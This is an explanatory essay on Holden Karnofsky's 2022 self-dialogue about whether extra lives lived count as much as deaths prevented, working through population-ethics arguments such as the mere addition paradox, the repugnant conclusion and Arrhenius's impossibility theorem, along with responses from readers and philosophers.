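# Holden Karnofsky's debate with himself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented

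## The post, the series it belongs to, and the question it asks

In March 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* on his blog, Cold Takes. In it, he considers whether bringing into existence a person who will live a good life counts as doing good, as saving someone from an early death does, and whether it counts for as much. He felt conflicted, so he wrote the post as a dialogue and argued both sides himself.

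The question bore on Karnofsky's job. He had co-founded GiveWell, which searches for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In 2022 he was co-head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Karnofsky recalls that Open Philanthropy was one of two major funders in the field, the other being the circle around the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He also explains that Open Philanthropy ranked its longtermist grants, the ones meant to improve the far future, in order of merit because it had trouble putting a number on what each one achieved. Any such number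 depends partly on an ethical judgment about how much to value a person who may never exist.

Karnofsky writes that preventing human extinction might be like saving the 8 billion people now alive, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion, an Our World in Data estimate of how many people could ever be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for well over 10^46, counting digital people, meaning minds that run on computers. Karnofsky thought some extinction risks, including those from advanced AI, were so big and neglected that they would deserve attention even on far lower estimates. In the dialogue, he sets that reason aside and considers only the philosophical reason for preventing extinction. He concludes that this alone would lead him to spend some of a hypothetical $1 billion on existential risk, but probably not most of it.

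### Future-proof ethics

The dialogue belongs to a series that Karnofsky opened on February 2, 2022, with *Future-proof ethics*. He starts from the bad moral record of common sense. People in earlier centuries accepted slavery, wife-beating and the hanging of homosexuals, and they judged right and wrong much as people do today, by intuitions absorbed from those around them. Karnofsky wants a way of making moral choices that people could still be proud of after much more moral progress, whether society's or their own. The best candidate he knows of has three pillars.

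The first, which Karnofsky calls systemization, is to find a few principles that one deeply believes and derive everything else from them, instead of consulting a fresh intuition for each case. Convenience, fashion, and disgust at people who seem different all distort intuitions, and some situations are too complicated for a gut reaction to be worth much. A handful of principles is easier to check for such faults than thousands of separate reactions. Karnofsky compares this with physics, where the law of gravitation predicts the behavior of unfamiliar falling objects better than a feel for how vases drop.

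The second pillar is thin utilitarianism. Karnofsky wants an "other-centered" ethics, based as much as possible on what other people need and want and as little as possible on the helper's own preferences. He relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that, for a fixed list of people, 1 to n, each person's welfare and the overall ranking of outcomes both obey the standard rules for rational choice under risk. Suppose also that the overall ranking respects unanimity, meaning that it treats two prospects as equally good if no one is better or worse off under one than the other. Then the overall ranking must be a weighted sum of individual welfares, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. Fixed weights give any two benefits an exchange rate. Saving a child from drowning is worth some definite number of educations, and sparing enough people a dust speck in the eye outweighs saving a life.

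This utilitarianism is thin because Karnofsky leaves so much out of it. He does not claim that well-being is only pleasant experience, and he does not accept that the ends justify the means. He keeps ordinary rules about honesty and promises, and adds up well-being only for choices such as where to donate or which career to pursue. When the doubting voice in the dialogue later asks whether everyone must now have as many children as possible, the utilitarian voice first replies that thin utilitarianism does not cover that decision.

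Sentientism, the third pillar, holds that anyone who can feel pleasure or suffer is a "person" for ethical purposes. Karnofsky includes farm animals, digital people and even a reinforcement learner, a type of AI system that learns from rewards. But this test applies only to beings who exist or will exist. Neither it nor Harsanyi's fixed list of people settles whether someone who might never exist has a claim on anybody. Karnofsky tries to answer that question in the dialogue on extra lives.

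Several readers on the Forum thought the aim of "future-proof" ethics was circular. They argued that past morals look worse than present ones because people judge them by present standards, and that a man from the year 1400 would think morals had declined steeply since his time. Karnofsky answered that "future-proof" means only that a view would still look good if we made progress, whatever progress turns out to be. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that calling a view future-proof gives no reason to accept it. For example, the prediction that wiser descendants will count possible people is only as strong as the arguments for counting them.

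### The two voices and the ground rules

Karnofsky gives the argument to two characters. Utilitarian Holden (UH) thinks possible future people count as beneficiaries of whatever lets them exist. Non-Utilitarian Holden (NUH) doubts it and raises objections. Both speak for arguments Karnofsky has really had with himself, he says, although this particular exchange serves mainly to set out UH's views and defend them against basic objections. (In the audio version his wife reads NUH.)

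Karnofsky asks readers to accept a thought experiment as it stands. If the choice is between preventing one untimely death and letting ten people live who would otherwise never have existed, replying that in real life one can usually do both doesn't answer the question. He also asks readers to grant an unconvincing step for the sake of argument, to see whether the rest would persuade them. Both rules are meant to separate what a person values from what they believe about the world. Someone who says "that choice never comes up" has stated a belief without revealing what they value.

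This is a reasonable way to find out what somebody cares about, but it is less useful to a donor deciding how much to rely on the result. One commenter argued that after isolating a question, one has to decide how much the answer should weigh among all the other considerations, and that people often skip this step. The commenter gave a deliberately silly example: rigorous research might prove that green objects are slightly better for people than red ones, and it would still be absurd to launch a campaign to paint everything green.

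### How a day at the beach can outweigh a death

UH begins the debate on extra lives having already argued, in the preceding dialogue, *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, that a modest benefit can outweigh any other ethical consideration if enough people get it. His argument uses a thought experiment with four buttons, of which you may press only one.

| Button | What happens if you press it |
|---|---|
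| 1 | Person 1 gets a relaxing day at the beach |
| 1A | There is a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people like Person 1 each get such a day |
| 2 | Person 2 gets a few hours at the beach |
| 3 | Person 2 escapes a 1-in-100-million risk of dying senselessly in the prime of life |

UH also relies on what he calls the "win-win" principle, that one should choose an option if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. He says anyone who refuses to do so is serving their own preferences and has stopped trying to help others.

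Button 1 beats Button 2 because a whole day at the beach is a bigger benefit than a few hours. More surprisingly, Button 2 beats Button 3. NUH at first says the opposite, but UH points out that driving about two and a half miles carries roughly a 1-in-100-million chance of a fatal accident, and people who like the beach happily drive further than that to get there. So Person 2 would rather have the few hours than the tiny gain in safety. Person 1 gets nothing either way, so Button 2 is the better choice under the win-win principle. It follows that Button 1 beats Button 3.

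If none of 100 million people knows which of them is Person 1, each has a 1-in-100-million chance of a day at the beach under either Button 1 or Button 1A. The two buttons are therefore equally good, so Button 1A is also better than Button 3. Since Buttons 1A and 3 have the same small probability of working, Button 1A would still be better if both were certain to work, which means that 100 million days at the beach outweigh one tragic death.

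Let b be the value of the beach day, s the value of the few hours, D the badness of the death and p the probability of 1 in 100 million. The early steps give b > s > pD. Button 1A is worth p × 100,000,000 × b, which equals b. So p × 100,000,000 × b > pD, and dividing by p leaves 100,000,000 × b > D. The same argument applies to benefits other than a beach day and harms other than death. People accept some small risk of any horror, including torture, for some modest benefit, so for every horror there is a number of modest benefits that makes the argument work.

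Karnofsky also gives a shorter version, which UH uses from then on. In it, the people concerned choose from behind a veil of ignorance, a device best known from the philosopher John Rawls, so they don't know which of them they will turn out to be. Each has an even chance of being Person 1 or Person 2 and would ask for Button 1, because a 50% chance of a beach day is worth more than a 50% chance of escaping a negligible risk. Karnofsky assumes that these people think clearly, so that what they choose is also better for them.

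The argument can be rejected at more than one step. One commenter rejected the driving step, holding that horrible experiences are bad in a way that missing a pleasant one is not. When told that this would keep him at home forever, he answered that he should still go out because other people need his help. Another favored "limited aggregation", on which numbers matter when the harms are of similar size, but trivial benefits never add up to outweigh a grave harm. Such views usually imply that the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. I am most suspicious of the last step, and a skeptic probably should be too, because it goes from everyone facing risks that nobody worries about to one person dying so that others can sunbathe. UH can reply that the policy was better for each of them in advance. Ethicists still dispute whether that is enough to justify it to the person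 who dies, and the button argument does not settle the question.

UH then applies the result to charity, using invented but roughly realistic prices. If $2,000 spent on bednets averts a child's death from malaria and $15,000 buys one American student a much better education, then $1 billion could avert 500,000 deaths or improve about 67,000 educations. Behind the veil, nearly everyone would choose the bednets, so UH would spend the whole billion on them as long as the price per death averted stayed the same. NUH would rather spread the money around. UH attributes that preference to the donor's feelings, since the people who might benefit gain nothing from the variety. By this reasoning, the entire budget should go to a group that is large enough and cheap enough to help, and the largest group is the people who might one day exist.

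But everyone in the button story exists whichever button you press. To extend the argument to extra lives, UH has to put merely possible people behind the veil along with actual ones, and the button story doesn't justify that step.

### What different views make of an added life

Whether he may do it is a question for population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In a simple example on which the main views disagree, a fund can pay for only one of two programs. The first saves Ana, who is 30 and would have 50 more good years. The second leads to the birth of Ben, who would otherwise never exist and who would have 50 good years in all. The example ignores effects on everyone else.

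On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. Each program adds 50 good years, so the two are equally good, though Ben's would be better if he were going to live to 80. Neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, Ben's program has no value, so the money should go to Ana. A person-affecting view usually supports the same choice, because it holds that an outcome can be better only by being better for particular people. Ana is better off if the fund treats her, but if Ben never exists, there is no Ben who has lost anything. The person-affecting principle is one reason to believe in neutrality, though a person could accept neutrality without it.

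### Some value, or equal value

Let w be the value of one extra life lived divided by the value of one death prevented. Under neutrality, w is 0. If the answer to the question in Karnofsky's title is a plain "yes", w is 1. Under the total view, w varies because value depends on well-being, not the number of lives. It is 1 if Ben lives 50 years and 1.6 if he lives 80.

Karnofsky asks in one sentence whether an extra good life is the kind of thing we should value, and in the next whether it is as good as a premature death prevented. Answering no to the first question settles the second, but answering yes establishes only that an extra good life has some value, not how much. A commenter on the Forum noticed that the title does not quite match the dialogue, which is mostly about whether additional good lives are at least somewhat good. The commenter found that claim more plausible than the claim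 that they are as good as deaths prevented. The commenter also accepted that a life could be bad to create yet good to save once it had begun, since some people seem to wish they had never been born without wanting to die now.

There is a less drastic reason for putting w below 1. If death is bad only because of the good years it takes away, then Ana's 50 years and Ben's 50 years look much alike. But the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Saving lives vs creating lives*, thinks death is plausibly bad in a further way, beyond preventing future goods. Failing to create Ben involves no death, so one can think his life well worth creating and still save Ana first.

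The gap between the two questions may matter less to a funder than to a philosopher. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had already raised this with Karnofsky in an email exchange, which Beckstead summarized in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Beckstead wrote that the case for putting the very long term first does not require creating a life to be as good as saving one, or even a constant fraction as good. If he is right, a donor could answer "no" to the question in Karnofsky's title and still have to take those 625 quadrillion people into account.

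## The utilitarian side's case for counting extra lives

UH begins by asking NUH to imagine a crowd of everyone who exists or could ever exist. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving long enough for a quintillion people (10^18) to live, the expected size of the crowd is 10^16, and only about 10^10 of them are alive today. UH thinks that if a donor asked the crowd whom to help, the answer would obviously be the possible people. NUH replies that UH has skipped a very big step, because a person who may never exist has no wishes to respect. NUH also doesn't think that making someone's existence more likely benefits them.

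UH tries to show that neutrality about adding people, the position NUH would rather hold, conflicts with other things NUH believes. He offers no direct proof that extra lives count. If his argument succeeds, it rules out neutrality but leaves several other views, and he still has to show that the total view is the best of them.

### Who benefits from climate policy

UH's first example is climate change. If its worst effects are 80 years away, most of the people who will suffer from them don't exist yet. NUH cares about those people, but he says his concern has nothing to do with whether they get to exist, because climate policy only makes their lives better or worse.

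UH answers that it does both. A carbon tax changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a few generations, the worlds with and without the tax contain completely different people. Nobody in the hotter world would have had a better life under the tax, because under the tax they would never have existed.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped modern population ethics, called this the non-identity problem. It refutes the most literal person-affecting view, which implies that cutting emissions costs people today a great deal and benefits almost nobody in the distant future.

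The problem came up again in March 2025 in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, asked him whether everything we do changes who will exist, so that we benefit none of those future people. MacAskill made an exception for aliens, whose identities don't depend on what we do today. St Jules largely agreed, but he pointed to "wide" person-affecting views. On these views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better for Alice to exist than for Bob to, but it doesn't follow that either of them existing is better than neither.

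NUH makes the same retreat. He says that for any given number of people, it is good if they are better off, whoever they turn out to be, but that having more people is neutral as long as their lives are reasonably good. The climate example doesn't count against this position, so UH needs another argument.

### Three worlds

UH describes three possible futures, scoring the quality of each life out of 10.

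| World | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion people at 8 | 40 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion at 8.1 and 5 billion at 7 | 75.5 billion | 7.55 |
| C | 10 billion people at 8 | 80 billion | 8 |

NUH agrees that B is better than A. Half of the people in B are slightly better off than the people in A, and the other half are extra people with good lives, whose addition he considers neutral. He also agrees that C is better than B, because the better-off half loses a tenth of a point and the worse-off half gains a full point. It follows that C is better than A. But C is A with another 5 billion people living equally good lives, and if adding them is neutral, C can't be better than A.

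This is a variant of Parfit's mere addition paradox. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the original as four claims that can't all be true: (1) adding good lives without affecting anyone else doesn't make a population worse; (2) of two populations of the same size, the one with both higher average wellbeing and more equality is better; (3) if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A; and (4) a population of at least ten billion people who all live very well is better than a much bigger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Denying the fourth claim means accepting what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

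UH uses the paradox against NUH's neutrality, but he can't easily stop the argument from going further. Suppose the extra people in World B had scored 5. The total would have been 65.5 billion, and putting everyone at 6.6 would have raised it to 66 billion. By the same reasoning as before, 10 billion people at 6.6 would be better than 5 billion at 8. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to the repugnant conclusion, the implication of the total view that people find hardest to accept.

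NUH could deny transitivity, but then his preferences would be circular. He would pay a little to move from A to B and a little more to move from B to C, and since he thinks C is no better than A, he would not object to moving back to A. Denying that C is better than B looks worse still. The comparison of A with B is easier to dispute.

NUH briefly wonders whether it might be bad for additional people to exist. UH replies that human extinction would then be great. That doesn't follow, because adding people might be bad only when their lives are worse than the average. If the best world is the one with the highest average well-being, A and C tie, B comes last, and we have no reason to welcome extinction. But the average view has serious problems too. As St Jules pointed out in the symposium, if the average life is torture, adding people who suffer slightly less severe torture would count as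 an improvement. In a footnote, Karnofsky also answers the objection that World B is worse because it is unequal. The scores already account for how people feel about inequality, so anyone who makes this objection must think inequality is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse.

NUH has a subtler reply, which is to take "neutral" to mean that a world with an extra person can't be compared with the world without them. He can then refuse to say whether B is better than A, which blocks the first step of UH's argument. "Neutral" can't mean that the two worlds are equally good, because adding a person with a life at 7 and adding the same person with a life at 8 would then both be exactly as good as adding nobody, even though the life at 8 is better.

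In the same symposium, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives an argument that makes that refusal harder to defend. He thinks he got it from Teru Thomas, who may have got it from Tomi Francis. The table below shows the four outcomes he compares, using invented names. A negative number means a life not worth living, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Jo | Kim | Lee | Max |
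|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| X | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Z | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

X seems clearly better than W, because two people with good lives exist in place of Kim, who would have had a bad one. X and Y are equally good, since each has three people at 5, 2 and 2. Y and Z contain the same three people, whose scores add up to 9 in both, so a utilitarian would rank them equal. (Mogensen writes that the total is higher in Z, but his own numbers give a tie, which is enough for the argument.) If X is better than W, and Z is as good as X, then Z is better than W. But Z is W with one more person, Lee, who has a good life, and on either meaning of "neutral" adding Lee can't be an improvement. Anyone who believes in neutrality must therefore deny that X is better than W, which Mogensen calls absurd.

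Lukas Gloor, another participant, rejected the ranking of Y and Z. He thinks it applies once the people exist, but that someone planning the population of an empty planet could defend choosing either. St Jules found the example "pretty compelling", but took it as evidence that there is no overall ranking of outcomes. That view would avoid the contradiction, and philosophers have built related formal theories in which the ranking of two outcomes depends on what else is available. NUH can't easily take this view, because he has already been ranking whole worlds against each other.

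### The chance of a terrible future

UH next argues against treating good and bad lives asymmetrically. He asks NUH to imagine preventing a dystopia in a distant corner of the galaxy, where almost everyone would wish they didn't exist, and leaving nothing in its place. NUH thinks this would be enormously valuable, so he now believes that preventing bad lives is good but preventing good lives is neutral. But every new life carries some risk of being bad. If that risk counts against creating someone, and the chance of a good life doesn't count in favor, then every birth has a possible downside and no possible upside, so the best future has no people in it.

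NUH doesn't accept that. UH then gives him a choice between extinction and survival, where survival means a 99% chance of a huge flourishing civilization and a 1% chance of an equally huge dystopia. Let extinction have a value of 0, the flourishing civilization a value of F and the dystopia a value of −M. If survival is at least as good as extinction, then

0.99F − 0.01M ≥ 0, and so F ≥ M/99.

A flourishing civilization is therefore at least 1/99 as good as the dystopia is bad, which Karnofsky rounds to 1%. With 10^18 people in each, the flourishing lives are worth at least as much as preventing about 10^16 horrible ones.

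The 1/99 comes from the 1% risk in the example. For a dystopia with probability p, the bound is p/(1 − p). Someone who would accept a 10% chance of dystopia therefore values the flourishing civilization at no less than a ninth of the dystopia's badness, but for someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance, the minimum is about a millionth. UH supplies the 1%, and NUH never says how much risk he would take. The bound also compares good lives with horrible ones, so to get the weight w from it, UH would have to say how bad a horrible life is compared with a premature death. If they are equally bad, w is at least 1/99.

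UH also assumes that NUH dislikes extinction because it would prevent future good lives. NUH might instead dislike it because it would kill the 8 billion people already alive. St Jules, who sees no value in creating people for their own sake, thinks preventing extinction is worthwhile for this reason. Let K be the value of preventing extinction apart from any extra lives. Survival is then acceptable if 0.99F + K ≥ 0.01M, which can hold even when F is zero if K is large enough.

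One percent of the dystopia's badness is equivalent to 10^16 horrible lives, or 1.25 million for each person alive today. If NUH adds up harms the way UH does, the deaths of the present population can hardly outweigh that. But NUH may refuse to add them up, or he may care about extinction for reasons that have little to do with anyone's well-being, such as the loss of everything people have built. UH has shown that NUH can't both give good lives no value and justify survival by adding up welfare, but he hasn't shown that NUH's horror at extinction was ever based on such a sum.

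### The very repugnant conclusion

NUH then objects to the total view by comparing two worlds. World D has 10^18 flourishing people. World E has 10^18 people who suffer horribly, plus N people whose lives are mediocre but worth living. On the total view, E is better than D if N is large enough. Suppose a flourishing life is worth +80, a horrible one −100 and a mediocre one +1. World D is then worth 8 × 10^19, and World E is worth N − 10^20. World E is better once N exceeds 1.8 × 10^20, or 180 mediocre lives for every horrible one.

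This is an instance of the very repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011) defines it in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* as the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, all equally well off, and any number of people with terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those sufferers and people whose lives are barely good. He thinks a person could accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But a fixed extra weight isn't enough. If suffering counted ten times as much, the conclusion would still follow once N rose to about 1.08 × 10^21. Avoiding it this way requires holding that no amount of mediocre happiness can make up for horrible suffering.

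Ball (2022) replies to Karnofsky in *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet*, a post on Ball's own blog. He argues that the total of people's happiness and suffering has no moral importance, because only individuals suffer or feel happy and nobody experiences the total. He accepts that this means not preferring more happy people to fewer. But the argument applies equally to deaths, since nobody experiences two deaths instead of one, and it would still be better to save two people than one.

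UH accepts the very repugnant conclusion and suggests that the aversion to it may be a mistake. People may be unable to grasp how many mediocre lives it would take, or something about the idea of making extra people possible may confuse them. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) supports the first explanation, listing reasons why intuitions about the ordinary repugnant conclusion may be unreliable. People struggle with huge numbers and are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. They may unconsciously imagine themselves as members of the populations they are comparing, which would bias them toward the one with better lives. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition it is a good one.

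One commenter on the dialogue designed a case to avoid these explanations. You can populate a twin Earth with one of two groups. The first is ten people as happy as the happiest person on the real Earth. The second is one person as miserable as the most miserable person on Earth, plus 8 billion people who live like the average resident of a modern industrialized country. A classical utilitarian would choose the second group, but the commenter would "definitely" choose the first. This case improves on NUH's example because none of the lives are barely worth living, although I doubt that anybody can picture 8 billion people either.

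Choosing the ten happy people over the second twin Earth has the uncomfortable implication that they are also preferable to the real Earth. The second twin Earth is better than the real one, where far more than one person is in misery and most people live less well than the average resident of a rich country. UH has already argued that enough days at the beach outweigh a tragic death, so he can hardly object to World E because it trades terrible harms to some people for small benefits to many.

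### Theory X and the choice of the total view

NUH still hopes someone will find a way of thinking about population that avoids both his problems and UH's, and he sees no need to accept one view that seems wrong to escape another. Parfit had the same hope and called the undiscovered theory Theory X. UH replies that philosophers have long searched for it and have instead produced theorems that strongly suggest it doesn't exist.

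In 2011, Arrhenius proved one of the most powerful of these impossibility theorems. He showed that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of the following conditions, which are simplified here.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. |
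| General Non-Extreme Priority | Lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as giving one person a slight benefit. |
| Non-Elitism | Bringing enough worse-off people up to just below the level of one better-off person is at least as good as keeping that person slightly higher. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some group of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding that group. |
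| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group with terrible lives together with any number of people whose lives are barely good. |

The total view satisfies the first four conditions and fails the fifth, which is slightly stronger than a ban on the very repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius's version is harder to dismiss than earlier theorems, which used a ban on the ordinary repugnant conclusion. People willing to accept that conclusion could ignore those theorems.

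Besides the five conditions, the proof relies on assumptions about the structure of welfare, including that a finite number of small steps leads from any quality of life to any other. Lexical views deny this, holding that no number of barely good lives can equal enough excellent ones. These views imply that somewhere between an excellent life and a barely good one, a seemingly small decline makes an enormous moral difference. Others dispute simpler results. In *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, Hyde argues against a theorem that Arrhenius published in 2000. If that theorem fails, there is still some hope for a Theory X.

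Even if the 2011 theorem is correct, it shows only that at least one of the conditions must be rejected. UH rejects the fifth and adopts the total view, for which he gives three reasons.

UH's first reason is that the total view is simple. It counts everyone, including people who might never exist, while views designed to make extinction neither the best nor the worst thing imaginable tend to become complicated without clear motivation. Simplicity matters to UH because he wants to derive his ethics from a few principles. But the average view is just as simple, so simplicity alone is not a reason to prefer the total view to it. The total view can also have troubling implications for risk. In the symposium, MacAskill imagined a happy, peaceful society that stays in the solar system and lasts another five billion years. He compared it with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10%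 chance of a society just as good and 20 times the size. The gamble has twice the expected total wellbeing, so a total utilitarian should take it. MacAskill finds that problematic, although he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too.

UH's second reason is that the very repugnant conclusion is easier to accept than what the other views imply. The paper by Zuber and colleagues gives this limited support. Its 29 authors, two of whom worked at Open Philanthropy, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the ordinary repugnant conclusion. They don't endorse the total view, and their agreement doesn't cover the very repugnant version. Baker (2024) replies that many philosophers still believe we must avoid the repugnant conclusion and its negative counterpart, the claim that enough barely bad lives would be worse than any number of hellish ones.

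Zuber and colleagues also report that Parfit came to think, late in his career, that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. UH can use this to defend the total view, but it weakens his argument against neutrality, which depends heavily on how implausible it is to welcome extinction.

UH's third reason is gratitude. Suppose you learned that a thousand years ago someone made a sacrifice to save your ancestors' lives. Aren't you glad to exist, he asks, and isn't your existence part of the good that person did? The example doesn't isolate the value of extra lives, because the rescuer also prevented deaths, which NUH already thinks is good.

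Karnofsky refers readers to an essay by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that removes this complication. Carlsmith imagines a stranger with a machine that can create Carlsmith and show in advance the whole life he would have. The stranger gives up a pleasant afternoon walk to create him. Carlsmith says he would thank the stranger as he would someone who had saved his life. He then imagines himself at the machine, looking at the life of a man who would love being alive, and finds that he doesn't feel neutral about whether to create him.

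Critics object on person-affecting grounds that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. Carlsmith answers that being created might be good for him without being better for him than the alternative. That may be right, but he can't settle the question for everyone by citing his own gratitude for being alive. Gloor observed in the symposium that some people with happy, privileged lives don't think they benefited from being born. Even Carlsmith, who is among the least neutral in this debate about creating new lives, grants that the pull to help existing people is intuitively stronger than the pull to create new ones.

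## The non-utilitarian side, and how fair a hearing a debate with oneself gives it

NUH weakens his position over the course of the dialogue. He begins by denying that anyone can help a person by making them exist, later allows that extra lives may matter up to a point, and finally refuses to choose a theory at all. UH has a quick reply each time, and NUH seldom presses him. Readers of the post, and later Karnofsky himself, found stronger arguments that NUH could have made.

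### Good for whom?

Utilitarian Holden predicts that a wiser society will find it unacceptable to have ignored possible people. Non-Utilitarian Holden replies that he doesn't think some types of people are less valuable than others. He argues that prejudice has victims, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later will never exist to be victims of anything.

NUH never explains why something can be good only if it is good for someone. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum offered an explanation from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. She thinks value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good or bad must be good or bad for somebody. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than Jill does, a utilitarian should want Jack to have it. Korsgaard thinks that would be better for Jack and worse for Jill, and that there is no further fact about whether it is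 better overall. On this view, nobody can add up value across people, and nothing is good or bad for a person who never exists.

The reader used this to defend the asymmetry between good and bad lives. Knowingly creating a person with a terrible life wrongs that person, but declining to create a happy person wrongs nobody. We also have duties to whoever will live in the future, so ignoring climate change would wrong the people of the hotter world, even though they would not otherwise have existed. Extinction would still be very bad for the people alive at the time, and for everyone in history who had worked for a future that never came.

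Karnofsky replied by asking why the present generation shouldn't do whatever suits it, if cutting emissions is simply better for some and worse for others. He also asked who is better off in the cooler world if completely different people live there, and whether it is always wrong to have a child, since any child might suffer terribly.

The reader answered that Kantians judge actions, and that two actions with equally good results can differ morally. For example, it would be wrong to make oneself a benevolent dictator to impose a carbon tax, but it might be fine to invent an addictive travel simulator that keeps people off planes. Asked to choose between two whole worlds, the reader admitted to "kind of dodging the question". On the risk of a terrible life, the reader suggested weighing it against fulfilling a duty to bring flourishing people into the world, "if we have such a duty".

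That last answer concedes too much, because if there is a duty to create flourishing people, then UH is right that good lives count in favor of creating them. The reader could have said instead that parents wrong a child only if the child's prospects were bad when they conceived it. If the child had a 99% chance of a good life, the parents took a reasonable gamble on its behalf, even if its life turns out badly. The chance of a good life would then excuse the risk without obliging anyone to take it.

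NUH can't adopt all of Korsgaard's view, though. He wants to use math to prevent as many premature deaths as his money allows, so he has to say that saving a thousand people is better than saving one. Karnofsky says NUH has many consequentialist intuitions, meaning he often judges actions by their results, but is not "all-in".

### When the verdict depends on the options

Another reader recommended a theory that would let NUH keep counting, which Teruji Thomas develops in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019). Thomas is one of the philosophers Mogensen credited with the four-outcome argument against neutrality. The reader thought the theory was the most promising way to avoid both the total view and the conclusion that nobody should have children. On theories of this kind, good lives can make up for losses elsewhere but don't otherwise make the world better, and how two outcomes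 compare can depend on which other outcomes are possible.

A rule much cruder than Thomas's shows how this blocks UH's argument from Worlds A, B and C. Under this rule, each person has a complaint equal to the gap between their score and the best score they could have had in any available world. People who never exist have no complaints, and the rule selects the world with the smallest total. Suppose the same 5 billion people score 8 in World A, 8.1 in World B and 8 in World C. The other 5 billion exist only in B, where they score 7, and in C, where they score 8.

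| Worlds available | Complaints in A | Complaints in B | Complaints in C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 billion | 0 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 5 billion | 0.5 billion | C |
| A and C | 0 | – | 0 | Either |
| A, B and C | 0.5 billion | 5 billion | 0.5 billion | A or C |

NUH can now agree that B beats A and that C beats B, and still deny that C beats A. He also doesn't have to keep switching between worlds, because if he knows about all three from the start, he can pick A or C and stick with it.

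The drawback is that B beats A when they are the only options, but becomes the worst of the three once C is possible. This violates most theories of rational choice. If you prefer fish to chicken, learning that the restaurant also serves beef shouldn't make you order the chicken. NUH can reply that C is relevant in a way that the beef isn't, because once C is possible, 5 billion people in World B are living worse lives than they could have had so that everyone else can gain a tenth of a point.

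Mogensen's example is harder for NUH. In outcome W, Jo has a good life and Kim has a bad one, scored at −2. In outcome X, Kim doesn't exist, Jo is just as well off, and two other people have good lives. If only W and X are possible, they tie under the rule, because Kim exists in just one of them and so could not have scored better in the other. NUH could fix that by treating nonexistence as a score of 0 for anyone whose life is bad, which gives Kim a complaint of 2 in W, so the rule selects X. But if all four of Mogensen's outcomes are possible, the complaints in each still add up to 4. In W and Z, Kim could have scored 2 instead of −2, and in X and Y, Lee could have scored 6 instead of 2. The rule therefore permits W, although Kim is miserable there and nobody gains from it. A more elaborate theory might avoid this result, but the reader who recommended Thomas conceded that such theories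 tend to be mathematically complex. UH, who likes the total view partly for its simplicity, would count that against them.

Thomas's other idea, that good lives can compensate for bad ones, gives NUH an answer to UH's gamble on survival, which carries a 1% risk of dystopia. If a flourishing civilization has value F and the dystopia −M, the total view values survival at 0.99F − 0.01M. NUH could say that good lives cancel out bad ones but any surplus counts for nothing, so survival is worth 0.99F − 0.01M or zero, whichever is lower. If F and M are equal, survival is worth zero, the same as extinction. NUH then no longer has to hope for extinction, and he can still prefer survival for the sake of people already alive. UH's argument shows that good lives must be able to make up for horrible ones, but not that they are worth anything beyond that.

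### Extra lives, up to a point

In the script, NUH takes a simpler position. He says he isn't indifferent to extra happy lives, but that it would be wrong if creating them were the main way he improved the world. He suggests that they may matter less beyond some point, or that perhaps no number of them can be more important than helping people who already exist.

On the first view, the billionth extra life might add a great deal and the quadrillionth almost nothing. On the second, helping people who already exist always comes first, so unless NUH limits what kind of help he means, giving one living person an afternoon at the beach would take priority over the existence of a trillion happy people.

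UH replies that both views contradict the principles of other-centered ethics. He has already argued that enough of any benefit can outweigh everything else, as enough days at the beach can outweigh a tragic death. NUH says only "Hmm", and he should have said more. In UH's beach argument, each person gains as much from a day at the beach no matter how many others get one. To apply this to extra lives, UH has to assume that coming into existence is the same kind of benefit, which NUH has denied from the start.

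NUH might value extra lives for some other reason. He could think that a universe with love and music in it is better than an empty one, and so the first billion lives could matter more than the next. One reader held a similar view, valuing variety over quantity and giving less weight to each additional life that resembles those already lived. But this kind of view doesn't reliably favor bednets. The same reader concluded that the survival of the species should come before the number or quality of lives today, because a longer history contains more variety.

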